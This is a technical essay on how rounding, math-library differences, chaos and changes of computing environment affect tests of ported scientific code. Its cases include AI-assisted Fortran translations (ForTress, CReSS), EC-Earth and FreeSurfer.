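**Sums.** An array library adds numbers in an order that the caller cannot see. NumPy combines partial sums, while a plain loop keeps one running total. Python's built-in sum began correcting for rounding errors in version 3.12, so upgrading the interpreter is enough to change the sum of ten copies of 0.1 from 0.9999999999999999 to 1.0.

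Some changes of meaning involve no arithmetic. A Fortran variable initialized in its declaration keeps its value between calls. If a routine declares n = 0 and adds 1 on each call, three calls give 1, 2 and 3, but a Python function that sets n to 0 on entry gives 1 every time. Dai and colleagues confirmed this kind of defect by running both versions of a routine.

Loose comparisons miss several of these differences. *LLM-Assisted Translation of Legacy FORTRAN Codes to C++* (Ranasinghe, Jones and colleagues, 2025) rounded outputs to four decimal places before comparing them, so it would have counted the two versions of 0.1 as equal. *Systematic LLM Translation of Legacy Scientific Code to Differentiable Frameworks* (Lahlou, Hawkins and Gentine, 2026) used agents to move a 19,000-line land-surface model from Fortran to JAX. Its module tests accepted relative differences of up to 10^−4. Single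 precision rounds with a relative error of at most about 6 × 10^−8, so most routines could run in the wrong precision and still pass.

A tolerance based on how much the reference code's own results vary is usefully stricter. *Evaluating LLMs for Translating Legacy Fortran Atmospheric Physics to GPU-Accelerated JAX* (2026) compared errors with the largest difference between any two builds of the Fortran original. Across six output variables, the worst of four JAX translations differed from the reference by 0.42 to 0.87 times that amount. Any change of meaning that the test inputs triggered must therefore have had a small effect, but the test could not detect changes in how ties or NaNs are handled if the inputs never produced them.

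### Why exp, log and pow differ between libraries

Results can also differ when the translator chooses the right function, because the new language calls a different math library. IEEE 754 requires basic arithmetic and square roots to be correctly rounded, meaning that the result is the representable number nearest the exact value, but it only recommends this for functions such as exp, log and pow.

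Correct rounding is harder for these functions because their exact values usually have infinitely many digits. A library typically reduces the argument to a small range and then evaluates a polynomial. For exp(x), it can write x as k·ln 2 + r, approximate exp(r), and multiply by 2^k. Libraries use different polynomials and tables, so their errors differ. The exact value may also lie extremely close to the midpoint between two doubles, and the library must then compute many extra digits to determine which double is nearer.

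Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, measured the errors of 13 libraries against a high-precision calculation. For single-precision functions of one variable they tried every input. Double precision has far too many, so their program tested random inputs, kept the intervals with the largest errors, and searched those more finely. The double-precision figures are thus the largest errors found, and the true maximum may be higher. These are their August 2025 results, in ulps, with 0.5 as the best possible score:

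| Function | GNU 2.42 | Intel 2025.2.1 | Microsoft 2022 | LLVM 20.1.8 | CUDA 12.8 (NVIDIA GPUs) | ROCm 6.2.4 (AMD GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp | 0.511 | 0.530 | 1.50 | 0.500 | 0.928 | 0.929 |
| log | 0.520 | 0.518 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.564 | 0.663 |
| sin | 0.516 | 0.518 | 0.799 | 0.500 | 1.52 | 0.800 |
| tanh | 2.21 | 0.556 | 1.44 | not available | 1.48 | 0.866 |
| pow | 0.523 | 1.73 | 91.3 | infinite | 1.84 | 1.40 |

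A small maximum error also limits how often two libraries can disagree. Intel's exp has an error of at most 0.530 ulps, so it can return the farther of the two neighbouring doubles only if the exact value lies within 0.030 ulps of their midpoint. If exact values are spread evenly between neighbouring doubles, that happens for at most about 6% of arguments. GNU's exp can do this only in a narrower range around the midpoint, so the two functions should differ for no more than about 6% of arguments, and then by one ulp. A climate model that calls exp billions of times will still use many such arguments.

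The largest errors come from unusual inputs. Microsoft's 91.3 ulps arose when pow raised a number just below 1 to a power of about 3.8 billion. LLVM's infinite error came from one overflowing case that returned −∞ instead of +∞. Less common functions can be much less accurate. GNU's Bessel function j0 was off by 4.5 × 10^14 ulps near 2.405, where the exact function crosses zero. The relative error there is 5 to 10%, but the absolute error is tiny because the result is so close to zero. Intel's largest error for j0 was 0.6 ulps.

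The same library can give different results on two machines. GNU's and Intel's libraries choose code at run time to suit the processor, for example to use fused multiply-add. Intel and AMD processors also implement the fast reciprocal square root instruction differently, which probably explains why Gladman and colleagues got better results from some Intel library functions on AMD hardware. Monniaux cited Intel's figures for its older 486 processor, with worst-case errors of typically 3 to 3.5 ulps, and advised against expecting consistent results across libraries or processor models.

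### What correctly rounded libraries change

Two programs that call correctly rounded versions of exp with the same argument get the same result, even from different libraries. Such functions are becoming common. The CORE-MATH project offers correctly rounded functions of one variable in single precision. In double precision, its functions return the correctly rounded value or print an error message if the input is an unknown hard case, according to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025).

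System libraries have begun to adopt this code. Version 2.43 of the GNU C Library imported seven functions from CORE-MATH, including acosh and erf. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, February 2026) reports that by then at least one library had a correctly rounded double-precision version of every one-variable function in the 1999 C standard except atan, cosh, sinh and tanh. Version 2.44 of the GNU library added cosh, sinh and tanh in July, according to *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available* (Huettel, 2026). Intel instead lets programmers choose between the default log and a correctly rounded cr_log, according to Zimmermann's August 2026 update.

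The overhead of correct rounding appears modest. Gladman and colleagues say that reference implementations of many correctly rounded functions outperform current libraries, but they can take more space. In a February 2026 mailing-list reply, Zimmermann gave the size of GNU's compiled acosh file as 57,696 bytes. Proving that a function is always correctly rounded also takes research. The bibliography *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* lists 2026 papers on the hard cases of sin, cos and tan and on GNU's atanh.

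Upgrading a math library can change the reference code's results. A Fortran program that used the GNU C library's old tanh, which had errors of up to 2.21 ulps, will sometimes print different digits after the system moves to version 2.44. A developer who recorded the expected output before the upgrade and tests the port afterwards could blame the translator for the difference. The reference configuration therefore has to include the math library's version.

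Even when the ordinary functions are correctly rounded, vectorised loops may call separate vector versions that are not. Dai and colleagues found this problem in the cloud simulator COSP2 and the wave model WAVEWATCH III. The Fortran reference used functions from libmvec, GNU's vector library, and direct AI translations did not reproduce those functions' results. One discrepancy, in a fourth power, reached 18 ulps.

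### How ForTress turns translations into rules

A language model may write np.round for an ANINT call even after someone has corrected the same mistake elsewhere. ForTress, the translator that Dai and colleagues built, therefore stores each correction as an executable rule. Each rule has a source pattern, a guard that limits where it applies (for example, by variable type or number of array dimensions), and code that writes the Python. A language model proposes the rules, but an ordinary program applies them, so the same Fortran and the same rules always produce the same Python. If no rule fits, the program stops there and asks the model for a new rule.

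ForTress then runs the translated code and the native Fortran on the same inputs. For both versions, it records each routine's arguments on entry and exit, along with the values that decide which branch the program takes. Comparing these records can locate the first routine that differs, even if a later step hides the difference in the final output. A second test puts translated routines into the original Fortran application, which can expose faults in shared data.

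The third check uses Lean, a system in which a small trusted program checks every step of a mathematical proof. The language model defines selected Fortran and Python operations in Lean, states that a rule preserves the result, and tries to prove or refute that statement. People check that the definitions match the languages and that the statement matches the rule. Lean accepted a proof that ANINT and np.round differ at 2.5, and then a proof that the repaired formula equals ANINT for every real number.

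The integer power problem in the table above was found in the same way. ForTress had translated `real(radix ** level, 8)` as `float(radix ** level)`, which gives 0.5 when `radix` is 2 and `level` is −1, while Fortran gives 0. The refutation led to a helper function that follows Fortran's integer rule. When Opus 5.5 worked without ForTress's rules, it kept the faulty translation.

Dai and colleagues tested the system on 17 benchmarks from 15 scientific programs. It translated 1,015 of the 1,021 routines that the benchmarks reached, a total of 105,631 lines, and left the other six in Fortran. All 17 benchmarks gave bitwise-identical output, across about 324 million compared values. The number of values compared ranged from 1,299 for an ecosystem model to 141 million for COSP2.

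Two of the original programs, the radiation code RRTMG and the aerosol model CARMA, read memory before writing to it, so their output could depend on whatever the memory already contained. Some of their tests matched only after Dai and colleagues filled the memory with zeros for both versions, so those results show agreement with a zero-initialized version of the original.

The system accumulated 193 rules and 188 audit records, each covering one translation decision or part of one. Of the records, 121 have checked soundness proofs, which show that the translated operation gives the corresponding result whenever the stated conditions hold. For 41 of those 121, the conditions go beyond what the general rule guarantees, so a guard or the caller has to enforce them. Another 25 concern behaviour outside the Lean model or need external guarantees, and 42 are unfinished.

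Reusing rules reduced the model cost for all 15 programs to $960, compared with $1,721 when Opus 5.5 translated each program directly. For 14 of the 15, rules from the other programs covered more than 90% of the rule types needed. But all 15 had been used to develop the system, so the experiment does not show how well it would handle unfamiliar code.

It is also unclear how much the proofs improved the benchmark results. Opus 5.5 alone, with the same execution feedback, matched Fortran bit for bit on 13 of the 17 benchmarks. Dai and colleagues credit the proofs with taking ForTress beyond the model's own ability, but the problems diagnosed on the other four benchmarks were libmvec's rounding and uninitialised memory, which the proofs don't cover. Testing the rules without the proofs would separate their effects, but the study reports only an estimated cost for that version. The proofs more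 clearly help with inputs that no benchmark reached, such as a negative exponent.

### What the proofs leave to testing

ForTress's Lean definitions use exact integers and real numbers and do not model IEEE 754 rounding, so a program can be proved correct and still fail in floating-point arithmetic. For example, a program could calculate floor(|x| + 0.5) and restore the sign of x. For real numbers this equals ANINT, including at negative halves, so a proof would succeed. In double precision, however, it returns 1 instead of 0 for 0.49999999999999994. ForTress's formula avoids the problem because subtracting a double's whole part from the double causes no rounding error, but that argument is not part of the Lean proof.

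Proofs over the real numbers also miss several other differences. In exact arithmetic, x·x·x equals pow(x, 3) and the order of a sum does not matter, but in floating point either choice can change the result. The real numbers also include neither NaN nor negative zero. Dai and colleagues matched GNU Fortran's powers by copying its order of multiplication and comparing the bits. If another compiler uses a different order, the rule would need new tests even though its proof would still be valid.

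Tests therefore have to cover everything that depends on rounding, special values or library versions. Ordinary production data may never contain an exact half, so testers have to add one, along with values just above and below it.

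## When does a difference in the last digit change a result?

Most rounding differences stay small. If two programs' values for an air temperature differ by one unit in the last place (ulp), the results calculated from them usually differ by an ulp or two. A difference can become much larger when a program subtracts nearly equal numbers, compares a value with a threshold, stops an iterative solver at a different step, or simulates a chaotic system.

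### Cancellation

The condition number measures how much a calculation magnifies small changes in its input. It is the relative change in the result divided by the relative change in the input, for the worst possible small change. For a function f of one variable, it equals |x·f′(x)/f(x)|. The square root has a condition number of 1/2, so it halves relative errors. For exp(x) the condition number is |x|, so for x near 20 it magnifies relative errors about twentyfold.

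For the subtraction x − y, the condition number is (|x| + |y|)/|x − y|, which is very large when x and y are nearly equal. Suppose a weather model in single precision subtracts the air pressures at two neighbouring points, 100,001 and 100,000 pascals. The condition number is about 200,000. Single-precision numbers of this size are 1/128 of a pascal apart, so if a port makes the first pressure one ulp higher, the difference becomes 1.0078125 pascals instead of 1. A change of about 8 parts in 10^8 in the pressure therefore changes the difference by almost 0.8%. In double precision, a one-ulp change would change the difference by only 1.5 parts in 10^11.

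The effect on the final result depends on the next step. If the program adds the difference back to a pressure of 100,000 pascals, the error is again a single ulp. If it uses the difference to calculate the force that drives the wind, the force is wrong by 0.8%.

### Branches at a threshold

An "if" statement can turn a one-ulp difference into a jump. The size of the jump depends on how far apart the results of the two branches are at the threshold. For example, a program might set evaporation to the smaller of a calculated amount and the amount of water present. The two amounts are equal at the threshold, so taking the wrong branch there changes almost nothing. But if the branch switches on a heating term, taking the wrong one adds or removes the whole term.

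Developers of climate models have long had to work around last-digit differences that change results. UCAR's *How do I verify that my port of the CCM* explains how to compare the atmosphere model CCM3 on two machines. The model's lake code tests whether one layer of water is denser than the next. When the densities are almost equal, rounding determines the answer, so the instructions add a margin of 10^−4 to the test. They also correct a line that calculates the time of day in seconds by subtracting the whole days from the date, multiplying by 86,400 and dropping the fraction. Because of cancellation error, a time of 3,600 seconds can come out slightly too low, and dropping the fraction then gives 3,599. The corrected line rounds to the nearest second.

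A threshold can also depend on the precision it was written for. When the developers of a French atmosphere model moved it from double to single precision, they had to replace fixed thresholds with functions that adapt to the number format, according to *The ARP-GEM1 Global Atmosphere Model. Part I* (2024).

### Iterative solvers

An iterative solver starts from a guess and improves it until an error estimate falls below a limit. Suppose each step reduces the error tenfold and the limit is 10^−6. One program gets an estimate of 0.9999999 × 10^−6 and stops, while the other gets 1.0000001 × 10^−6 and takes one more step. Their answers differ by about 9 × 10^−7, which is roughly nine billion times the rounding error of one double-precision operation.

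Many solvers calculate the error estimate with a global sum, whose rounding depends on how the program divides the work among processors. In a 2002 study of what affects the accuracy of a regional weather model, Thomas and colleagues found that the iterative solver was the part most sensitive to the processor configuration, according to a paper on a global atmosphere model (reposted by TMCnet, 2013).

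Both answers in the example meet the accuracy the developer asked for. Requiring more accuracy should bring them closer together, but a difference caused by a wrong coefficient would remain.

### Chaotic growth

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially. If the difference starts at δ0 and doubles every T days, after t days it is δ0 · 2^(t/T). Growing from 10^−16 to 1 takes log2(10^16), or about 53 doublings. A single-precision rounding error of about 6 × 10^−8 grows to 1 in about 24 doublings.

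*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) measured an error doubling time of about one day in GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. At that rate, a double-precision rounding difference would take 53 days to reach order one. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 33 to 37 hours from the errors of several AI weather models, which it describes as consistent with estimates for conventional models. The same rounding difference would then take 73 to 82 days.

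These times are probably too long for a conventional model, because very small differences grow faster at first. *Scale-dependent Error Growth in Navier–Stokes Simulations* (2022) found that the growth rate in turbulent flow depends on the size of the eddies involved, so no single doubling time fits the whole process. In runs of the US atmosphere model CAM5 without clouds, radiation and similar processes, a temperature difference of about 10^−14 K grew to about 10^−12 K in two days, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven hours. Differences grew much faster in the full model.

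The CAM5 result comes from *A new and inexpensive non-bit-for-bit solution reproducibility test* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Wan and colleagues attribute the fast growth partly to division by small numbers and to "if" statements, in a passage reproduced in *Towards Ensuring Statistical Climate Reproducibility of Earth System Models* (Mahajan, Kelleher and colleagues). The model's 30-minute time step also contributes, because each step makes a large change to the state. The radiation code also seeds its random number generator with the last digits of the pressure, so changing one of those digits produces a different series of random numbers. In test runs with one-second steps, calculating radiation only once reduced the differences by about three orders of magnitude.

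Differences also spread across the map. When Ancell changed the soil moisture in one area of the weather model WRF (*The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*), numerical noise travelled outwards at 3,800 km per hour, about three times the speed of sound. After 40 minutes the temperature 2,000 km away had changed by about 10^−5 K, and rainfall differences appeared after two to three hours. *Seeding Chaos* (Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues, 2018) attributes the spread to formulas that use values from several neighbouring grid points at every step. Where moist air was rising and forming clouds, the noise could grow within a day into differences as large as a region of heavy rain.

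Eventually the growth levels off. In GraphCast, the mean squared difference between two runs settled at around twice the climatological value, which is what you would expect from two unrelated days of weather. Beyond that point, comparing the port's weather with the original's on a given day can't distinguish a correct port from a faulty one, because both would disagree completely with the original.

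Chaos can hide a real error even in a short test. UCAR describes a trial in which developers deliberately lowered a mixing coefficient in the ocean part of a climate model. The ocean and atmosphere exchanged data only once a day. By the time the atmosphere received the altered ocean data, rounding differences had grown as far as they could, so the altered model passed the test.

### Why long-run statistics can survive

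A chaotic model loses information about its exact starting state as it runs, but its equations still determine which states are common and which are rare. A system is ergodic if long runs visit its states in the same proportions from almost any starting point. Two correct ports of an ergodic weather model can produce different weather every day and still produce the same average temperature and frequency of rain. A wrong coefficient changes the equations, so it can change those averages.

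Kay, Deser and colleagues (2015), in *The Community Earth System Model (CESM) Large Ensemble Project*, ran a climate model 30 times to the year 2100, starting the first run in 1850 and the rest in 1920. Twenty-eight of the runs differed from the first only in their initial air temperature, by about 10^−14 K. Every run warmed by about 5 K, and the amount of warming varied by only 0.4 K across the runs.

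Regional results over shorter periods varied much more. Between 1979 and 2012, winters on the US East Coast warmed by about 3 K in one run and cooled by about 3 K in another. If the second run had come from ported code, a scientist could easily have blamed the translation for the difference. An average has to cover enough time or area to reveal a port error, and how much is enough depends on the quantity being averaged.

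### When the statistics change

Rounding can also change long-run statistics directly. For example, a program can lose small increments, as the single-precision clock does when it stops after 194 days. Single-precision numbers near 300 are about 0.00003 apart. If a model adds 0.00001 K every five seconds to the temperature of soil at 300 K, each addition is rounded away, and the soil stays at 300 K instead of warming by 0.17 K a day. Averaging over more years doesn't remove this error.

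Another problem is that a computer has only finitely many states. Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, studied simple chaotic formulas, including the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Single precision has about 1.07 billion numbers from 0 to 1. Two of them can round to the same next value, and their paths are identical from then on. The number of values in use therefore shrinks, and fewer than a million remained after 100 steps. Every run eventually falls into a repeating cycle, which can depend on the starting value.

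Ah-Weng and Coveney compared the distribution of x with the exact one, using a distance that bounds the error in the average of x. When the simulation started from evenly spread values, this distance fell to 0.0005 after 95 steps, then rose towards 0.097, about 200 times as much, as the run continued. More precision did not always help, since removing one binary digit reduced the long-run distance to 0.016. Reordering the arithmetic would also change the cycles, so two faithful ports of such a formula could give different long-run averages.

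Ah-Weng and Coveney suggest that reduced precision may have worked well in forecasting because a weather model has vastly more possible states than a formula with one variable. *Climate Modelling in Low-Precision* (2021) tested the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. In single precision, the long-run statistics approached those of double precision, and the effect of rounding was small compared with the variation between runs. A 16-bit format with very few significant digits changed the statistics.

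Statistics are less dependable while a system moves from one stable condition to another. *Clean Numerical Simulation* (2016) compared double precision with 90-digit arithmetic in small chaotic systems. Rounding changed the averages during the transition but had little effect on them once the system settled. A port that reproduces a steady climate could still differ from the original in a simulation of an abrupt change.

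### The CReSS port

The AI-assisted port of CReSS shows several of these effects in production code. CReSS has about 260,000 lines of Fortran, including 387 parallel regions (loops or groups of loops that run in parallel). Hoshino and colleagues chose a typhoon simulation of the western Pacific in September 2022, with about 103 million grid cells roughly 2 km wide. It used 162 of these regions, which became the kernels to port. The agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and 4.6, kept the Fortran and added compiler instructions for running each kernel on a GPU.

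The saved inputs and outputs for each kernel came from its last call in a CPU run of 360 time steps, or 30 simulated minutes. The agent built a small program around each kernel. The team checked that this program reproduced the saved output on the CPU before testing the GPU version. A failure on the CPU would point to a mistake in extracting the kernel or its data.

The tolerance of 10^−5 applied to the error |z − y| / max(|y|, 10^−20), where z is the new value and y is the saved CPU value. CReSS runs in single precision, so this tolerance is 84 to 168 ulps, depending on y. Five kernels exceeded it even after the team had ruled out translation mistakes.

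**bruntv.** This kernel calculates a temperature with exp and log, then tests whether it is at or below 233.16 K, about −40 °C. The CPU got 233.16002 K and the GPU got 233.16000 K, one ulp lower. Single precision can't represent 233.16 exactly and stores it as about 233.1600037. The GPU's result equaled this stored value, so the program applied a correction for latent heat (the heat released or absorbed when water changes phase), which it skipped on the CPU.

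Such near-ties are likely on a grid this large. If the 103 million temperatures were spread evenly over 100 K, about 16 would lie in any one-ulp interval around the threshold. The two processors would take different branches only in the near-tie cells where their results also differed.

**disptke.** Intermediate values from exp, log and square root calculations differed by about 25 ulps between the CPU and GPU, which suggests that the two used different versions of these functions. Cancellation then magnified the difference, which had to grow by a factor of only three to seven to exceed the tolerance.

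For **cloudcov**, the CPU value was exactly zero and the GPU value differed from it by 1.9 × 10^−8. Dividing by 10^−20 turned this into a relative error of about 2 × 10^12. With this formula, any result larger than 10^−25 fails when the reference is zero. The error formula caused the failure, and an absolute tolerance for values near zero would have prevented it.

The **siadjst** and **swadjst** kernels both adjust cloud properties, and each contains a comparison that came out differently on the GPU. One tests qi > dqi and the other tests qc > dqc, where qi usually denotes cloud ice and qc cloud water.

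The CReSS developers' decision to accept all five differences seems reasonable for the latent-heat case, because real air does not change its behaviour at exactly 233.16 K, and a temperature one ulp above the threshold is no more correct than one on it. But the decision covers only the states the team saved. One of the agent's extracted kernels was missing a branch that the original used earlier in the run but not in its last call. The kernel passed its test, and the error appeared only after the team put the kernels back into the full model.

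The team also tested the full model by comparing its highest and lowest pressure perturbations (departures from a reference pressure) after 360 steps with values supplied by the CReSS developers, about 1,141 and −3,927. Each had to match within one part in 10,000. The maximum differed by 1.0 × 10^−5 and the minimum by 5.6 × 10^−5, so the port passed.

This test can catch serious mistakes, and failures during integration helped the team find faulty kernels. But it reduces 103 million cells to two pressures and does not directly check rain, humidity or wind. It also gives slow errors little time to build up. If an error in the radiation code cooled the air by an extra degree per day, the temperature would be off by only 0.02 K after 30 minutes, which might hardly affect the pressure extremes. A typhoon forecast covers days, long enough for such an error to matter.

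The advantage of the short run is that chaos has had little time to amplify small differences. In Ancell's experiment, rainfall differences took at least two hours to appear. After 30 minutes, the team could still have compared whole fields cell by cell. *Nine time steps* describes a climate model test that needs only nine steps because it checks many variables against an ensemble, a set of runs with slightly different starting states.

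The result of 5.6 × 10^−5 is also hard to interpret without knowing how far rounding alone would move the minimum pressure. A second CPU run, with the initial temperatures changed by one ulp, would have given an estimate. That run would have taken about 57 minutes at the 9.51 seconds per step the team measured on the CPU.

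## How far do scientific results shift when only the computing environment changes?

Several teams have run the same program in different computing environments to measure how much a new compiler, library, operating system or processor changes the results. None of the teams translated the code, so the shifts they found can occur without a translation error.

### EC-Earth3 on two supercomputers

EC-Earth is a European climate model that links an atmosphere, an ocean, sea ice and land. Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues (2020), in *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model*, asked whether moving it between supercomputers would change the simulated climate. They used a Cray machine in Reading, England, and an IBM machine in Barcelona. Both had Intel processors and Intel compilers, but the processor models, compiler releases and supporting libraries differed.

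The team first ran each model version twice for a year on one machine with identical settings. The results matched bit for bit, so any later difference had to come from the change of environment. They then ran an ensemble of five 20-year simulations on each machine, with constant pre-industrial conditions. Within an ensemble, the runs started from sea surface temperatures that differed by about 10^−4 K. Each run in Reading started from exactly the same state as its counterpart in Barcelona.

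For each run, the team calculated how far 13 variables, such as air temperature, rainfall and sea ice concentration, were from a set of observations. They measured the differences at every grid point before averaging, because regional differences can cancel in a global average. The observations served only as a fixed reference, so their quality did not matter. This gave each variable five scores per machine. The team compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and counted a variable as different if the result was significant at the 5% level.

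In version 3.1 of the model, four of the 13 variables differed between the two computers. If the tests were independent, chance would produce four or more differences only about 0.3% of the time. Climate variables are linked, so the true probability is higher, but the size of the sea ice difference makes chance an unlikely explanation. In September, when Antarctic winter ice is extensive, the Barcelona runs had much less of it, and the gap between the two averages was more than twice the range of the five runs on either machine. A scientist who started a simulation in Reading and finished it in Barcelona could have mistaken the effect of changing computers for a real loss of Antarctic sea ice.

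On the first simulated day, surface water in the Barcelona runs was already fresher in bands along parts of the Antarctic coast and saltier in the rest of the Southern Ocean. The bands lined up suspiciously with the model's grid. Saltier surface water is denser and mixes more easily with the water below, which can stop ice from forming. Massonnet and colleagues suspect that a Fortran array in the river runoff routines lacks a proper declaration, so its starting values depend on the compiler. They did not confirm this, and they could not explain why water far from the coast was saltier on the first day.

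The team had also seen another sign of a fault. They never managed to run version 3.1 with Intel's -fpe0 compiler option, which stops a program when it divides by zero or performs certain other invalid operations. The model ran with the option off, but they think errors were still occurring, with effects that depended on the machine.

When the team repeated the experiment with version 3.2, none of the 13 variables differed. Air temperature differed at 1% of grid points, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. This time the team used Intel's "strict" arithmetic setting in Reading and the looser "precise" setting in Barcelona, so the choice of setting had no detectable effect on the simulated climate. The strict setting slowed the model by 3.6% on one machine and 3.9% on the other.

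Massonnet and colleagues suspect that version 3.1 had a bug that version 3.2 no longer has. But they had compiled version 3.1 with neither arithmetic setting, so the second experiment changed both the model version and the compiler options. Running version 3.1 with the newer options would have helped separate the two explanations.

The test could also have missed a difference in version 3.2, despite the successful result. With five runs on each machine, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the averages are at least two standard deviations apart. Massonnet and colleagues cite work on a French climate model in which reliable comparisons of surface pressure and rainfall required about 70 simulated years.

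The paper concludes that scientists should assume a climate model is not replicable in a new environment until a test suggests otherwise. Replicable here means that the results are statistically indistinguishable, which is less strict than bit-for-bit identical. One failure in two versions of one model cannot show how common the problem is, but it justifies testing each move to a new environment. The EC-Earth consortium has adopted the protocol as a standard test for new versions.

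### Ten results from one atmosphere model

Hong, Koo and colleagues (2013) found much smaller effects in *An evaluation of the software system dependency of a global atmospheric model*. They ran the atmosphere model GRIMs in 20 environments with different combinations of compiler, parallel communication library and optimisation level, and got ten distinct results. Two clusters with different processors gave bit-identical results when they used the same compiler and library. Versions 8, 9 and 10 of one compiler also gave the same result, but version 7 gave a different one.

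The team compared ten-day forecasts using the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather that is typically around 5.5 km. With a grid spacing of about 200 km, the standard deviation across the ten environments was 3.17 m after five days and 10.60 m after ten. With a spacing of about 50 km, it was 2.66 m after five days and 16.24 m after ten. The ten-day figure was larger on the finer grid because that grid simulates smaller features that add to the growth of differences.

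These shifts hardly changed the quality of the forecasts. Forecast error varied between environments by less than 0.5% after five days and less than 2% after ten. For a day of extreme rain in Korea, the highest simulated rainfall averaged 288 mm, with a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, or 1.6%.

Hong and colleagues simulated the summer of 1996 in ten computing environments, and then from ten starting dates, to compare the effect of the environment with that of slightly different starting weather. Average global rainfall ranged from 3.388 to 3.397 mm a day across the environments and from 3.387 to 3.395 mm a day across the starting dates. The environment therefore added about as much uncertainty as forecasters already accept from imperfect knowledge of the starting weather.

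Global rainfall is an insensitive measure, however, and might hardly change if a fault mainly affected the ocean around Antarctica, as in EC-Earth. The team also compared maps of rainfall and pressure patterns, which give more detail. But GRIMs used observed sea temperatures in these runs, so the test could not show how an error would build up in a simulated ocean.

The GRIMs team found one real bug with a simpler check, which required the model to produce bit-identical results on any number of processors. A failure led them to an error in the parallel code. They kept the computing environment the same and changed only how the work was divided, so they did not have to separate a small error from the effects of a new compiler.

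### Access to climate-model code

Independent researchers can repeat these experiments only if they can get the code. In *Code accessibility and code quality across phases of the models*, García-Rodríguez, Rodeiro-Iglesias and Añel (2026) tried to obtain the code for 262 models from the first six phases of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, which compares climate models from around the world. They obtained it for 59. They got none of the models from the first two phases, because nobody had preserved the code, and none of the EC-Earth versions on their list.

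In their preprint on reproducibility, they used a program that scores Fortran code against good programming practice without executing it. They did not run the models or compare computing environments. The scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6 out of 10, with no clear improvement from one phase to the next. A low score may mean that code is hard to maintain, but it does not show that the code's output is wrong. The missing code is a more direct obstacle to checking an AI port, because a tester who cannot run the original has no reference to compare the port with.

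### Brain scans

Brain-imaging programs turn a scan into measurements such as the volume of a brain region or the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version*, processed 30 scans repeatedly with FreeSurfer. Repeated runs on one workstation gave identical results, as did runs on different Macs with the same operating system version. Changing the operating system version or the type of workstation changed the measurements. The table gives the average size of the differences across brain regions, ignoring whether a measurement rose or fell.

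| What changed | Volume | Cortical thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Mac OS X 10.5 to 10.6 | 3.3–4.1% | 1.4–1.6% |
| Mac to Hewlett-Packard workstation | 3.4–4.3% | 1.5–1.6% |
| FreeSurfer 4.3.1 or 4.5.0 to 5.0.0 | 8.6–8.9% | 2.7–2.8% |

For comparison, the last row shows the effect of new FreeSurfer methods. Even the operating-system upgrade changed volumes almost half as much as the new methods did. The difference between workstation types may not come from the hardware alone, because the Macs ran a 32-bit version of FreeSurfer and the Hewlett-Packard machine ran a 64-bit version.

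Some of these shifts are close in size to the effects that doctors look for. In one study that Gronenschild and colleagues cite, the cortex was 2.3 to 13.6% thinner in people with Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people of similar age. In Alzheimer's patients, the parahippocampal gyrus, a region whose shrinkage may be an early sign of the disease, was 14% smaller on one side of the brain and 28% smaller on the other. Changing the workstation or operating system altered the measured volume of this region by up to about 5%.

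Changing the computing environment mostly moved individual measurements up or down with no consistent direction. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Gronenschild and colleagues found no significant shift in any region's volume between workstations or operating systems, and significant shifts in thickness in at most four of 68 regions. A study that processes every scan on one system would therefore mainly have noisier data. If a study processed patients' scans on one system and healthy volunteers' scans on another, a consistent shift could look like an effect of the disease. The researchers advise against changing systems during a study without repeating the analysis.

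Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, traced similar differences to their source. They ran the same compiled programs on two Linux clusters, one with a 2006 version of the GNU C library and the other with a 2013 version. They used the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B|/(|A| + |B|), to compare the brain regions A and B that the two clusters marked on a scan. The coefficient is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap.

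A simple program that separates the brain from the rest of the head gave identical results for all 150 people. A second program, which classifies the tissue of the cortex, gave slightly different results for everyone, with an average Dice coefficient of 0.9997. The differences were larger in a longer analysis that outlines 15 structures deep in the brain, where only 286 of the 2,250 outlines were identical. Most Dice coefficients stayed above 0.9, but some fell as low as 0.59, particularly for small structures. A coefficient of 0.59 means that 41% of each outline lies outside the other, if the two are the same size.

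To find the cause, Glatard and colleagues recorded millions of calls to the mathematical library on both clusters and compared the records. For the deep structures, the first difference appeared after 43 million calls, when the single-precision cosine function returned results one ulp apart for the same input. The program later rounded some numbers to integers and used them as loop counts. The sequences of calls on the two clusters soon diverged, probably because some loops had run a different number of times. In the other programs, the first differences were also one ulp and came from the exponential and sine functions.

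The team also analysed brain-activity scans from 37 people, and the results differed for 12 of them. The differences began when the program corrected for head movement. The corrections differed by less than 10^−5 mm and 0.096 degrees, but a later step that adjusts the brightness of the images magnified these differences. For two people, the program found a different number of activity patterns, 47 instead of 48 for one and 55 instead of 57 for the other.

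This program normally uses a new random seed for each run, and changing the seed affected the results about as much as changing the operating system did. Researchers who accept the seed's effect have little reason to reject a port for an equally large difference, but they have reason to ask whether the results from either the original program or the port are precise enough to use. Glatard and colleagues suggest using higher precision in the sensitive parts of the code, though they did not test this.

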